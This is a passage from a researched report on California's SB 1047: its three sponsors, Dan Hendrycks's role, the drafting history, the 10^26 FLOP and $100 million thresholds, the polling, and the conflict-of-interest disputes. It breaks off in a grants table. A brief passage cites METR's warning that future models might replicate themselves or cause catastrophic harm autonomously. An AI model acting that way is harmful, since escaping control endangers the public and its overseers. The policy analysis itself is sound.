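# The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Dan Hendrycks as sponsors of California's SB 1047

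## The three sponsors and how the bill was written

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test for catastrophic dangers and guard against them. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

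In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill or helps develop it, and then campaigns for it. The legislator who carries the bill is called its author, but in Congress that legislator is called the sponsor. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, explained this difference when he discussed SB 1047 in May 2024 on Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*.

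The Action Fund is the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit that the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks directs. In May 2023 Hendrycks organised a one-sentence public statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

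### What the bill required

The bill's main duties fell on developers of "covered models". The first test for a covered model was the amount of computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The bill also put duties on operators of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would need a million seconds, or a little under twelve days, to reach 10^26.

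In the March 2024 text, the bill also covered a model below the compute threshold if its developer could expect it to perform about as well as one above it. By June, Wiener had removed that clause and added a second test, that the training compute cost more than $100 million at market prices. In the August version, anyone who spent $10 million or more fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) became responsible for the result. If they spent less, the original developer stayed responsible.

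The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, lists the harms the bill addressed under "critical harm": chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage; serious crimes that a model commits autonomously, causing casualties or damage on the same scale; and other harms of comparable severity.

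The podcast 80,000 Hours, on which Calvin appeared in August, summarised the bill's duties as they stood late that month. A developer had to write a safety and security plan and take "reasonable care" to keep its model from causing or enabling a critical harm. The plan had to cover protection against theft of the model, a way to shut down every copy under the developer's control, tests for dangerous abilities, and safeguards against misuse. The developer had to publish its test results and undergo an outside audit each year. The bill barred retaliation against employees who reported violations. The June text also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and gave them 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state attorney general could sue, and civil penalties could reach 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first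 violation and 30% for later ones.

Earlier versions were stricter in form. Under the March text, each developer had to decide before training began whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. The developer had to certify that finding under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Trade associations called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on 2 April, that they had misread the text, because a developer who could not make the determination could still train the model if it took precautions. The committee conceded that some obligations were "arguably overly vague". In August Wiener removed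 the perjury clause and the new office.

Calvin called the bill "pretty remarkably modest and deferential to companies". It had no licensing regime, no strict liability and no testing by the government. He presented it as a way to write into law the promises that the leading companies had already made at the White House and at a summit in Seoul.

### From a statement of intent to a bill

Wiener came to the subject through conversations at gatherings in San Francisco where researchers and entrepreneurs argued about the future of AI. In September 2023 he published SB 294, an intent bill that set out what he wanted a law to achieve and left the detailed provisions for later. He then looked for organisations that could help supply them and, by Calvin's account, got in touch with the three future sponsors.

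CAIS was poorly suited to do that work itself because it is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which limits how much a charity may lobby. The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby far more freely. Calvin said on the May podcast that CAIS created the fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, were sending inquiries and CAIS wanted an organization that could do more direct policy work.

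The dates do not fit this account neatly. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, dates the Action Fund's formation to July 2023, two months before SB 294. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, dates the fund's determination letter, the tax authority's ruling on its status, to September. Calvin later said that the fund was formed after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". According to an editor's note in *California's Controversial AI Bill*, Friedman's July 2024 article in the online magazine Pirate Wires, Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS set up the fund, and Wiener then asked the fund to co-sponsor. If that order and the July date are both right, Wiener was talking to CAIS before he had published anything. The fund had two employees and revenue of $718,870 in 2023.

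### Who wrote it

Pirate Wires claimed that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". According to other accounts, Hendrycks himself drafted the original text. Pirate Wires was more guarded about his role, writing that he "appears to have been deeply involved" at each stage. It focused mainly on his company ties.

Friedman's evidence does not fully support the claim. It consists of Calvin's podcast remarks, a detailed thread in which Hendrycks defended the provisions shortly after the bill's introduction, a campaign page that the Action Fund paid for, and Hendrycks's testimony to a legislative committee on 2 July. This evidence shows that Hendrycks knew the text well and worked for its passage, but not who drafted any given clause. Elsewhere in the same article, Friedman says only that the fund "helped craft" the bill.

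Calvin said that the Action Fund gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff "made the final call" on what went in. In the podcast's transcript, which is garbled at this point, he also mentions amendments to the bill's language, which suggests that the advice extended to wording. Three months later he told 80,000 Hours that the sponsors had put "additional technical meat on the bones" of the senator's intentions. He said that some legislators leave such matters to their staff, but that Wiener was closely involved in the details. *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives Wiener more credit, saying that he wrote the bill and then revised it after wide consultation.

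Calvin had a reason to play down his employer's part, since a bill looks better as a senator's work than as a lobby's. But his account is compatible with a weaker form of the Pirate Wires claim. Sponsors in Sacramento routinely supply drafts, and a sponsor can supply much of a first draft while the bill's author keeps control of it. The public record shows that Wiener's statement of intent came before the detailed bill, that the sponsors contributed technical substance, and that Wiener had the power to accept or refuse changes. It doesn't show who first wrote the definition of a covered model or the safety determination. Only the working drafts and the correspondence between the offices could show that.

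More people shaped the final text than either side's account suggests. Whoever wrote the original, the bill the legislature voted on was no longer simply the Action Fund's draft. The Senate Judiciary Committee worked out a definition of "artificial intelligence" with Wiener and others, and the June version used a very similar one. In June the Assembly committee put the Frontier Model Division under a five-member board, removed an exemption for some models and required audits by accredited outsiders. In August Wiener adopted much of what the AI company Anthropic had asked for.

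### What each sponsor brought

The sponsors' letters to the California Senate Judiciary Committee show a fairly clear division of interests. CAIS focused on catastrophic risk. (The committee's analysis lists the Action Fund as the formal sponsor but attributes the letter to CAIS, and much of the coverage also blurs the two.) Its letter cited the 2023 statement on extinction and new demonstrations of AI agents that could write code and take hundreds of actions without supervision. It relied most on METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that had tested early versions of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. METR held that developers could no longer assume that systems more capable than GPT-4 and Claude would be unable to replicate themselves or cause catastrophic harm. This was a reason for checking new models even if no existing model had been shown to be dangerous. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade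 group, dismissed such dangers as "speculative fiction".

Economic Security California Action came from a different tradition, progressive economic policy, and its letter hardly mentions catastrophe. "AI is inarguably among America's most concentrated markets", it argued, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft control access to both cloud computing and large models. They also own businesses further up and down the supply chain, so they can favour some customers over others. To address this, the March and June texts of the bill would have required cloud operators and developers of covered models to publish a uniform price schedule, and would have banned unlawful discrimination in price or access. Universities and public bodies could still have received discounts.

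The group's other interest was CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill would have set up for researchers, startups and community groups. Senator Scott Wiener's office launched the bill with a press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, that quoted the group's director, Teri Olle, almost entirely on CalCompute. She said a public cloud would open up the data and computing power for advances in health care and disaster response. Even Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, commended the inclusion of CalCompute. These parts of the bill have little to do with extinction, and they are the best reason to doubt that SB 1047 contained only what one organisation wanted.

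Encode Justice, which Sneha Revanur founded as a teenager, brought a network of about a thousand young activists in several countries. In its letter, the group restated the bill's safeguards in plain language and stressed that models of the relevant size did not yet publicly exist. In the launch press release, Revanur spoke of guardrails to protect "our generation and future generations". The policy analyst Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, later credited the group with recruiting more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to the cause. He noted with some irritation that several of them did not believe in catastrophic risk from AI.

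### The joint campaign

The campaign's website explained the bill under the heading *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*. It grouped the duties by stage (before training, before release and after release) and said the bill did not cover the vast majority of startups. The page that the Action Fund paid for urged visitors to write to their legislators. When the bill failed, the three groups issued a joint press release that listed a media contact for each.

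The April analysis lists 38 supporters besides the sponsors, and nine opponents, all business or industry associations. The committee's summary refers to "a host of tech companies and labor organizations", which somewhat overstates the support. The only union body listed is a district council of iron workers, and many of the other supporters are AI safety organisations, such as Redwood Research, FAR AI and student groups at Harvard and MIT, or small AI companies and investors. The coalition broadened later. By August Calvin could name the service workers' union SEIU, the Latino Community Foundation and the software company Notion as supporters, and in the last weeks SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women wrote to the governor.

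The sponsors also paid for polls. CAIS commissioned David Binder Research to survey Californians. The poll found that 77% supported the proposal and 86% considered AI safety rules an important priority for the state. The question described a requirement to test the most powerful systems before release. If tests showed that a system could be used to cause a catastrophe (the examples included the power grid and biological weapons), the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the attorney general. The question summarised the duties fairly but did not mention costs or the opponents' objections. The national affiliate of Economic Security California Action put a nearly identical question to registered voters across the United States through YouGov and found 78% support.

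Senator Scott Wiener's office cited polling of this kind as proof of "overwhelming, bipartisan support". In the California Chamber of Commerce's own poll, 28% were in favour, 46% against and 26% neutral. Its question mentioned a new state agency, small startups paying tens of millions of dollars in fines, and companies leaving California, but not catastrophic harm. A small startup could hardly have faced those fines, given how much computing a covered model needed.

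The gap of almost fifty points between two polls on the bill reflects the wording of the questions more than the views of Californians, most of whom had presumably not read the bill. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, asked a shorter question about safety tests and liability, and support in its three polls rose from about 59% in July to about 70% in late August. The most useful figure comes from a survey whose wording supporters and opponents of the bill worked out together. It found 62% of Californians in favour and 25% against, a clear majority but well below the sponsors' number.

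## Why the bill counted computing power, February to June 2024

The sponsors' polls asked about tests for the most powerful AI systems. A law has to define those systems, ideally in terms a developer can check before paying for training. SB 1047 did this by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. A developer can estimate that number in advance, but has no comparable way to calculate how dangerous the model will be. For a language model, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data would need about 3.6×10^25 operations, or FLOP.

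### From warning signs to a number

Wiener argued for the 10^26 FLOP threshold in an explanation that the California Senate Judiciary Committee printed in April. He wrote that the average performance of AI models rises predictably with the compute used to train them, while performance on any one task also tends to rise, but less predictably. The largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25 FLOP. Developers and independent auditors had found no hazardous capabilities in them, but had seen warning signs that much larger models might have some. Wiener therefore considered it "prudent and reasonable" to test models above 10^26 FLOP before deployment.

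The argument depends on both parts of its first step. Average performance is predictable, so a model with ten times the compute will very likely be more capable, but performance on single tasks is not, so nobody can tell in advance whether the model will be better at helping with a nerve agent. That is a reason to test the model even if nobody believes that a 10^26 model is dangerous. The argument doesn't single out 10^26, since the same premises would also have supported a threshold of 5×10^25.

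On the warning signs, CAIS's letter relied on METR's view that developers should check systems "more capable than Claude and GPT-4". That threshold is based on capability, and translating it into a number of operations requires Wiener's claim that capability follows compute. The printed passages of the letter include neither that claim nor the 10^26 figure, though the figure does appear in Encode Justice's letter.

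Calvin defended the number on Cognitive Revolution in May, after Dean Ball said he had never heard a scientific basis for it. Calvin replied that it marked the next generation of models, which companies might release later that year or the year after. He cited OpenAI's study of whether GPT-4 helped people make biological weapons. He said GPT-4 had helped a little, though not much more than Google did, and that a larger model might help a good deal more.

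Ball called this a "vibes based argument". He said that people could have argued the same about GPT-4 when GPT-3 was the newest model, and that some did. Calvin accepted the parallel. He thought companies should have kept an open mind about GPT-4, and that they had done so by testing it and releasing it after finding that it couldn't do the worst things.

Ball was right that no experiment had located a danger at or near 10^26 operations. But Calvin's answer is good enough to justify requiring developers to test for danger, which is a small burden on a large developer if the results are reassuring. It is weaker support for the duties that applied regardless of the test results, such as annual certification and the ability to shut a model down.

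The committee also relied on the precedent of President Biden's executive order. The order used 10^26 to decide who had to report to the federal government, while SB 1047 used it to decide who had to take precautions and could face penalties. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, evidently because its drafters had concluded that one number would not suit every kind of risk. The bill did not copy this lower threshold.

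Wiener also wanted the figure in a statute because "any executive order can be changed by any president", as he told Semafor (*AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, 2024). Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### What Hendrycks said

Hendrycks made a different case when he testified to the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July. According to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), he introduced himself by describing his research. He said he had contributed the GELU activation function, a component of ChatGPT and other models, and some of the most widely used benchmarks for testing what models can do. He had also worked with the company Scale AI to build a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. He said such technical work was not sufficient, and that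 clear legal requirements would give companies "powerful incentives" to put safety first. He did not mention 10^26 or explain why compute should decide who the bill covered.

He had a chance to do so later in the hearing. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, had just attacked the cost and compute limits, and Wiener asked that Hendrycks be allowed to respond. Hendrycks talked about voluntary commitments, the subject of the legislator's original question. He said that Meta and Microsoft had disbanded teams working on responsible AI, that safety staff were leaving OpenAI, and that companies needed "some actual incentives" to keep their promises. He said the bill should get ahead of the risks and "just target some of the most severe ones".

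His other statements from that summer are no more specific. In the Semafor interview, published on 5 June, he discussed Trump and called reducing AI risks a bipartisan issue. When the Assembly passed the bill in August, Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted him in the press release *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*: "As models become more powerful, we need workable solutions". This statement is compatible with Wiener's argument from compute but makes a different point.

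Hendrycks returned to compute in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. They wanted governments to know where advanced AI chips are and to keep them away from rogue actors. The paper neither repeats nor withdraws the case for a training threshold. In these appearances, Hendrycks argued for SB 1047 on the grounds that it is better to act early and that promises are unreliable. Those arguments would have supported a bill with almost any sensible definition of a large model.

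### The benchmark clause

The first version of the bill defined covered models by capability as well as compute. *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, a February 2024 essay by AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the text as Wiener introduced it. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024", or if its developer could reasonably expect similar performance on common benchmarks. The text also covered models that fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability.

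By March the second route had become more exact. It covered a model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to match or beat a model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The words "in 2024" fixed the standard at what that much compute could achieve that year. The first route also included those words, but the committee noted that they were left over from drafting, and Wiener agreed to delete them.

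Counting operations has a known weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. The benchmark clause would have kept coverage at roughly the same level of ability as the compute needed to reach it fell. If a developer could match the 2024 standard with 2×10^25 FLOP by 2027, the clause would have covered that model, which a pure compute test would have missed.

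The bill left unclear which models it would cover. The Senate committee asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Nathan Labenz, the host of Cognitive Revolution, said that a developer using fewer than 10^26 operations might not know whether the bill applied. Calvin agreed that nobody could yet predict a model's performance precisely before training it, but said that under the bill a developer whose model turned out surprisingly good would not be in trouble, provided it then added the safeguards.

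Even sympathetic readers found that the clause covered more than the argument for it justified. Mowshowitz thought the clause was clear and that at most three existing models might plausibly qualify: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps Claude. But Wiener argued that existing models lacked hazardous capabilities and that testing should begin with the next generation. If Mowshowitz read the February text correctly, it could have covered models that Wiener considered safe. Ball, who opposed the bill, objected that a performance test does not account for the size of the developer's budget, which began the dispute about startups.

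The amendments of 5 June removed the clause. Developers could now calculate in advance whether a model would cross the threshold, but the bill no longer adjusted automatically for better algorithms. Within two weeks, analysts for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted this gap. They wrote that GPT-4 was unlikely to be capable of a critical harm, but that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might one day be, as training data and model designs improved. The European Union had already set its own threshold at 10^25. The analysts also considered that the bill's threshold could become too low. In five years, models of 10^26 FLOP might be harmless and commonplace compared with models of 10^27 to 10^29, and testing them rigorously would waste everyone's time.

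The committee's remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state office, reset the compute threshold by regulation from January 2027 and review it every year. The Division would have to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards, and target the models posing the greatest risk. Calvin had said in May that the bill's drafters had considered such a power and left it out. Ball had warned on the same podcast that a regulator would feel pressure to lower the threshold. He said regulations often depend on company size, and firms generally want to grow. But firms want to use less compute for the same result, so a fixed threshold covers less over time unless someone lowers it.

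### The $100 million test

The June amendments also made training cost a condition for coverage. In February, the law firm Akin Gump had noted in *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that systems above 10^26 FLOP would cost over $100 million to train. Encode Justice gave the same figure in its letter, and both used it to describe how large such a model was. From June, a newly trained model was covered only if it exceeded both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost. The developer would assess that cost itself, using the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

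How much this changed depends on the price of chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2024. It then performs 1.44×10^18 operations an hour, so reaching 10^26 takes about 69 million chip-hours. The cost is that number multiplied by the hourly price of a chip.

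| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Compute above which a model is covered |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $278 million | 10^26 |
| $2 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1 | $69 million | 1.44×10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88×10^26 |

In May 2024, Labenz assumed a price of $4 per chip-hour and estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost between the low hundreds of millions of dollars and half a billion. At that price, the new cost test did not change who was covered. Below $1.44 an hour, a developer can pass 10^26 FLOP without spending $100 million, so the cost test alone decides who is covered. Faster chips have the same effect as cheaper ones, so a chip twice as fast at $2 an hour gives the figures in the $1 row. The bill also adjusted the $100 million threshold for inflation from 2026, which would raise the $1.44 cutoff slightly.

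When Mowshowitz read the amendments, he complained that a law that would have grown stronger over time would now grow weaker, because each fall in the price of computing would raise the amount of compute a model could use without being covered. He thought the cost of 10^26 FLOP might drop below $100 million before the end of 2024, after which the 10^26 threshold would have no practical effect. Better algorithms would add to the problem by giving developers more capability from each operation.

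He did not think the damage would be great in the short run, because the biggest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model. Anyone training at the threshold in 2026 would then be following a larger model that the bill did cover. This reasoning holds only if dangerous abilities appear first in the most expensive models and the state can respond before cheaper ones catch up. The Assembly committee's analysts saw that the second condition might fail. The committee's amendment let the Division change the compute figure but not the cost figure, so they wrote that the legislature might have to act again if models trained with 10^26 operations became cheap and proved dangerous.

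### Compute as a proxy for danger

In the spring, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had attacked the whole approach, writing to the Senate committee that such thresholds would become "obsolete within a year". They also argued that the definition equated size with risk, so it would burden large, responsible models and miss small, malicious ones. They were responding to the March text, which included the benchmark clause, so part of their complaint stopped applying in June. Their objection about small models became stronger, because the clause had been the only way to cover an efficient model below 10^26.

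At the July hearing, Stoica objected that the bill would try to make models safe by limiting cost and compute, although safer cars and planes cost more to build. The bill set no such limit. As the Assembly committee had said in June, a developer could train a model of any size if it met the bill's duties. But Stoica was right that a threshold gives developers an incentive to stay just below it, and a developer near the line would have had some reason to skimp on extra training, including training meant to make the model safer.

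Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Smaller recent models often beat much larger old ones because of better data and training methods. Techniques applied after training, such as giving a model tools or letting it reason at length, can improve it greatly while adding little or nothing to the compute counted. No one can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She concluded that the thresholds then in use were likely to fail, and preferred thresholds that change as the field does and combine compute with other measures of risk.

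Wiener had already conceded part of this, since he gave the unpredictability of single tasks as a reason to test. Hooker's other points are stronger objections, because if a small model with good data and good tools can do what a large one does, 10^26 operations is the wrong threshold for testing.

The governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a more limited use of the number in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but argued that it correlates with capability, that developers can estimate it before training, and that outsiders can verify it. No other available measure, they argued, did all of this as well. They therefore recommended compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Tests and risk assessments should then determine what a developer must do.

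By that standard the bill became a worse filter as it moved through the legislature. The spring versions exempted the developer of a large model if it could show that the model had no hazardous capability. In June the Assembly committee removed the exemption, partly because developers had to make that judgement before the model existed. The committee's other reason was that the bill was, in its analysts' words, "predicated on the notion" that advanced models are "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold", which went further than Wiener's explanation. Heim and Koessler's argument does not support that premise. Some duties still depended on test results, including the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. But the bill had now lost both provisions that corrected for the threshold's errors, the benchmark clause for dangerous small models and the exemption for harmless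 large ones.

How soon the 10^26 FLOP threshold would go out of date depends on the pace of algorithmic progress. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 model after one year with about 3.5×10^25 FLOP. On this estimate, "obsolete within a year" was an exaggeration, though it would be less of one if progress were faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performed better the longer it reasoned before answering. A training total does not include the compute used for that reasoning.

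The cost test would have limited the Division's power to extend the bill to more models. At the same rate, by January 2027, when the Division could first have changed the compute threshold, a developer could match a 10^26 model of June 2024 with roughly 7×10^24 FLOP. On the table's assumptions, at $2 an hour, that costs about $10 million. Even if the Division had lowered the compute threshold to 7×10^24, the bill would not have covered the new model, because its training would have cost a tenth of the cost threshold, which only the legislature could change.

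## The attacks on the sponsors' motives, from June 2024

The June amendments that ended the exemption for harmless large models also made outside audits compulsory. Until then, the bill had only required the proposed Frontier Model Division to set up an "optional" scheme for accrediting auditors. On 18 June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered an amendment that would bar developers from using or releasing a covered model without a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor, starting in January 2028. Four weeks later Gray Swan, an AI security company that Dan Hendrycks had co-founded, announced its public launch. Some of the bill's critics then moved from criticizing its text to questioning the motives of the people behind it.

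Critics claimed that Hendrycks stood to profit from the bill, that the bill served large AI companies or Elon Musk, and that money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, drove the campaign for it. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

### Gray Swan and the audits

Gray Swan launched on 16 July 2024 with two products, Shade and Cygnet, after working in secret. Hendrycks had testified for SB 1047 two weeks earlier. By 17 July, people online were suggesting that he had a conflict of interest. He replied that the bill's audits resembled the work of the accounting firm PwC. An auditor, he said, would ask "did you actually do the stuff you said you did", not whether the testing had been good enough. He wrote that Gray Swan neither intended nor planned to offer such audits, and that as an adviser he took no part in any effort of that kind, there or elsewhere.

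On 19 July, Brandon Gorrell made the accusation at length in Pirate Wires, in the same article that credited the Action Fund with writing the bill. (Sanjana Friedman's name is at the top of the page, but she wrote the magazine's separate explainer on the bill.) Gorrell saw "what could be a significant conflict of interest". In his view, Hendrycks might make money from a market the bill would create, and would also gain power over the industry if Gray Swan's tools became the accepted way to judge whether a model was safe.

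Gorrell called Hendrycks's replies "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". He argued that a firm like PwC could only audit data that somebody had already collected, and that developers could collect it with a tool like Shade, so Gray Swan would profit from the bill without auditing anyone. He also pointed out that Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", a grander title than adviser, and that having no plan to offer audits is different from ruling them out.

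Six days later, on 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) wrote that it held no position on SB 1047, would not become a compliance auditor, and would not design its products to satisfy the bill's audit requirements. It said that to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict", Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity.

That settled the matter of audits but did less to answer Gorrell's point about test data, since auditors can still use results from a tool that wasn't designed for audits. On that point, Gray Swan said only that its business model was independent of the bill and that it built products for AI developers of every size. The second part is a reasonable defence because very few developers would have trained a covered model, though those few would have had plenty of money to spend on testing. Pirate Wires reported that Gray Swan had also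 won a contract worth about £129,000 from the British government to work on safeguards and measure models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Gorrell took the contract as a sign that the company was getting close to regulators, but it is equally good evidence that a market for such testing existed where SB 1047 would never apply.

### What the bill's text supports

The audit mandate was added four months after Wiener introduced the bill, in an amendment that the Assembly committee presented as its own. That timing counts against the idea that Hendrycks wrote the mandate for his own company to exploit. The committee's analysts mention "the author and sponsors" when they explain the purpose of an exemption for publicly available information, but not when they explain the audits. The sponsors could still have suggested the audits in private, though no public document shows that they did.

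But the earlier text did create work for outside testers. The committee's marked-up copy of the bill shows that, before the June changes, a developer's safety protocol had to identify specific tests and describe them in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. The testing had to take account of modifications by "third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities", meaning people who deliberately try to bring out a model's dangerous skills. Developers also had to conduct audits, using third parties "as appropriate". The bill therefore gave developers a reason to hire firms that probe models for weaknesses well before it made audits compulsory, and its testing duties were to begin before 2028.

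Gorrell's rejoinder therefore holds in a modest form. Any law that requires safety tests brings business to people who sell them, and the people who know enough to advise on such a law often work in that trade. Legislators can accept this if they know who owns what. While his organisation advised on the bill and he testified for it, Hendrycks owned part of a testing company that had not yet launched publicly.

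His comparison with PwC was accurate for part of the text. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them, which is the kind of audit he described. But under the June amendments, auditors would also have certified that developers were meeting their requirements in the bill's main section, which included putting "reasonable safeguards" in place and keeping any model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm off the market. An auditor could hardly certify this without forming some view of whether the testing was good enough.

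Pirate Wires published an editor's note withdrawing its claim that the Frontier Model Division could designate auditors. The Division would have accredited auditors under the June amendments, so the original claim was closer to the truth than the correction suggests.

Giving up the stake removed any future profit from Gray Swan. It is also fairly good evidence that Hendrycks did not back the bill for money. In late July the bill was still alive and had passed the Senate 32 to 1, so someone who had backed it for money would have had good reason to keep the stake. But he acted only after the criticism, and he could have disclosed or sold his interest before he testified. The divestment also did not resolve Gorrell's worry about influence, since Hendrycks continued to advise the company.

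After the veto, Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company equity. Readers questioned the figure, and Alexander added in a footnote that the Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount". The $20 million was equity in Musk's company xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down. Gray Swan did not give a value for the stake in its statement.

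### Large AI companies and Elon Musk

Many opponents of SB 1047 called it an attempt at regulatory capture by the biggest AI developers. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves, usually by making life harder for smaller competitors. According to Alexander, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, xAI supported it, and Anthropic came round after Wiener adopted its suggestions. He thought the opposition of three of the biggest developers proved the accusation "exactly wrong".

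Companies do not normally lobby against a law they have arranged for their own benefit, so their lobbying against SB 1047 is strong evidence that they did not arrange it. It is weaker evidence about the bill's effects, because a company can dislike a rule that hurts its competitors more. Whether SB 1047 would have hurt startups depended on its thresholds. Anthropic is the best candidate for a company that shaped the text, but the removal of the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause in August reduced the burden on every developer the bill covered.

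Alexander also looked at the stock market, mainly to show that the bill would not have ruined the industry. His figures are also relevant to the capture argument, because if the law had protected the large companies, the veto should have lowered their share prices. After the veto, shares in Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law, so the veto should have moved prices by only about a third of the law's full effect. If the law would have changed Alphabet's value by 3%, for example, the veto should have moved its shares by about 1%. Changes of that size happen on ordinary days, so the test rules out a very large gain or loss but not a moderate one.

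The suspicion about Musk stems from Hendrycks's role as safety adviser to Musk's company xAI, which he took on in 2023. Shortly before, his centre's newsletter had warned that a new Musk company would probably increase competition between developers and leave less time for safety. According to TIME, Hendrycks emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company planned to handle safety, and the conversation led to the job. He did not meet Musk until late in the interviews. He took a salary of $1 a year and no equity, to avoid conflicts of interest, and said that his warning about competition still stood.

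Musk endorsed SB 1047 in late August 2024, more than six months after Wiener introduced it. That timing fits a famous ally whom the campaign had hoped to recruit better than it fits a secret patron. Alexander guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for the endorsement, which would mean that Hendrycks, who advised Musk's company xAI, had influenced Musk rather than the reverse. Supporters valued the endorsement because Musk was hard to portray as an enemy of technology. The bill would also have given xAI the same duties as OpenAI and Google if it became the "top-tier" developer that Hendrycks told TIME he expected.

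Even on a salary of $1, an adviser gains access and standing, and may come to share his employer's view of the industry. But without shares, Hendrycks would have gained nothing directly if the bill had slowed xAI's rivals.

Hendrycks made a similar arrangement with Scale AI, which labels data that other companies use to train their models. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported in November, about six weeks after the veto, that Hendrycks had joined Scale as an adviser. He said he had no equity and joked that the job paid twelve times as much as the one at xAI, "namely $12 a year instead of $1". He had been working with Scale on research and model testing for the past year, so the relationship overlapped with the campaign for the bill. One result of that work was the weapons test he had cited in his July testimony. Goldman suggested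 that Scale might value Hendrycks's connections, including his closeness to Musk, who was about to take a post in the Trump administration. Hendrycks was still advising xAI on the same terms in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor page for a conference in Singapore.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Pirate Wires described CAIS as closely associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. It said CAIS had received "around $10m" in grants from Open Philanthropy, which it called the movement's philanthropy arm. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

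The funder's records give a higher total. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) covers the first general grant and lists three others. Good Ventures, the foundation that made grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, gives dates for the middle two. Its *Center for AI Safety* (2023) dates the grant for the fellowship and prizes, and its page on general support dates the larger one.

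| Date of award | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes |
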